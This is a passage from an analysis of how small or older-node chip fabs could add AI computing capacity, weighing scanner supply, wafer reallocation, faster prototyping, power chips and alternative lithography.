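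If each 7 nm wafer needs 40 immersion exposures, the fab would need seven immersion scanners. ASML expected to make about 130 in 2026 and planned to raise that by 30% in 2027, so a buyer would have a better chance of getting seven immersion scanners than three EUV machines. The owner would still have to license a 7 nm process from one of the few companies that have one. TSMC already has 7 nm lines, and switching them to AI chips would be faster than building any new fab.

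The same is true at 3 nm. Moving a quarter of smartphone wafers to AI would add as many accelerators as two mini-fabs, and the only delay would be the time needed to process and package the wafers. Improving installed scanners would add even more capacity. Based on Patel's count and ASML's plans, roughly 340 EUV scanners will be in use at the end of 2026. If the fabs' other tools could keep up, making each scanner 10% faster would be equivalent to adding 34 new ones, enough for almost 10 GW of chips a year, which is more than the whole gigafab phase would supply. Evertiq reports strong demand for such upgrades.

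### Indirect gains

Small fabs could help more by getting better designs into production sooner than by making AI chips. Suppose new designs double the computing from each wafer every two years. If every design reached production two months sooner, output would be about 6% higher at any given time. Patel expects about 20 GW of new AI capacity in the United States in 2026, and 6% of that is 1.2 GW, slightly more than the 5,000-start mini-fab would supply. But a prototype is a poor guide to the final chip unless both are made with nearly the same process. A small line at an older node could speed up work on packaging, power supply and optical links, but faster prototyping in TSMC's own fabs would be more useful for the processor itself.

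Small fabs suit power and control chips, which work well at old nodes. Every accelerator needs dozens of these chips to convert and regulate its current. If each accelerator uses 10 cm² of them, a gigawatt needs about 3.3 million cm², or around 1,000 200 mm wafers a month for a year, after losses. A single small fab could supply that, but it would add computing only if these chips ran short, as they did for carmakers in 2021, when missing chips worth a few dollars stopped car production.

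Moving small orders from large fabs to small ones would free little capacity for AI chips, because most of these orders are for sensors, analogue parts and older logic, which don't use 3 nm tools. TSMC could in principle reuse the floor space and engineers, but it would have to refit the space first.

Technicians can practise on a small line without risking expensive wafers, which could relieve the shortage of people who install and repair tools. But a small line wouldn't train the specialists whose scarcity limits scanner production, such as those who make the optics for EUV machines at the German company Zeiss. Patel guesses that there are fewer than a thousand of them.

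### What would change the ranking

A fast, precise lithography machine that could be mass-produced would do the most to increase the AI computing small fabs could add. If a company made 100 such machines a year, each a fifth as fast as an EUV scanner, they would support almost 6 GW of new chip output annually. The gain would end once memory chips ran short, unless the new machines printed those too.

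AI chips that need no stacked memory would especially help older-node fabs. One existing example is Taalas's single-model chip, which uses a 6 nm process with a few EUV layers. A 7 nm version would need no EUV layers, so a quickly built 7 nm fab making such chips would avoid the shortages of scanners, memory and packaging. That fab could be the fastest of the five routes to useful new capacity for a company that expected to run the same model for a year or more and could spread it over dozens of chips.
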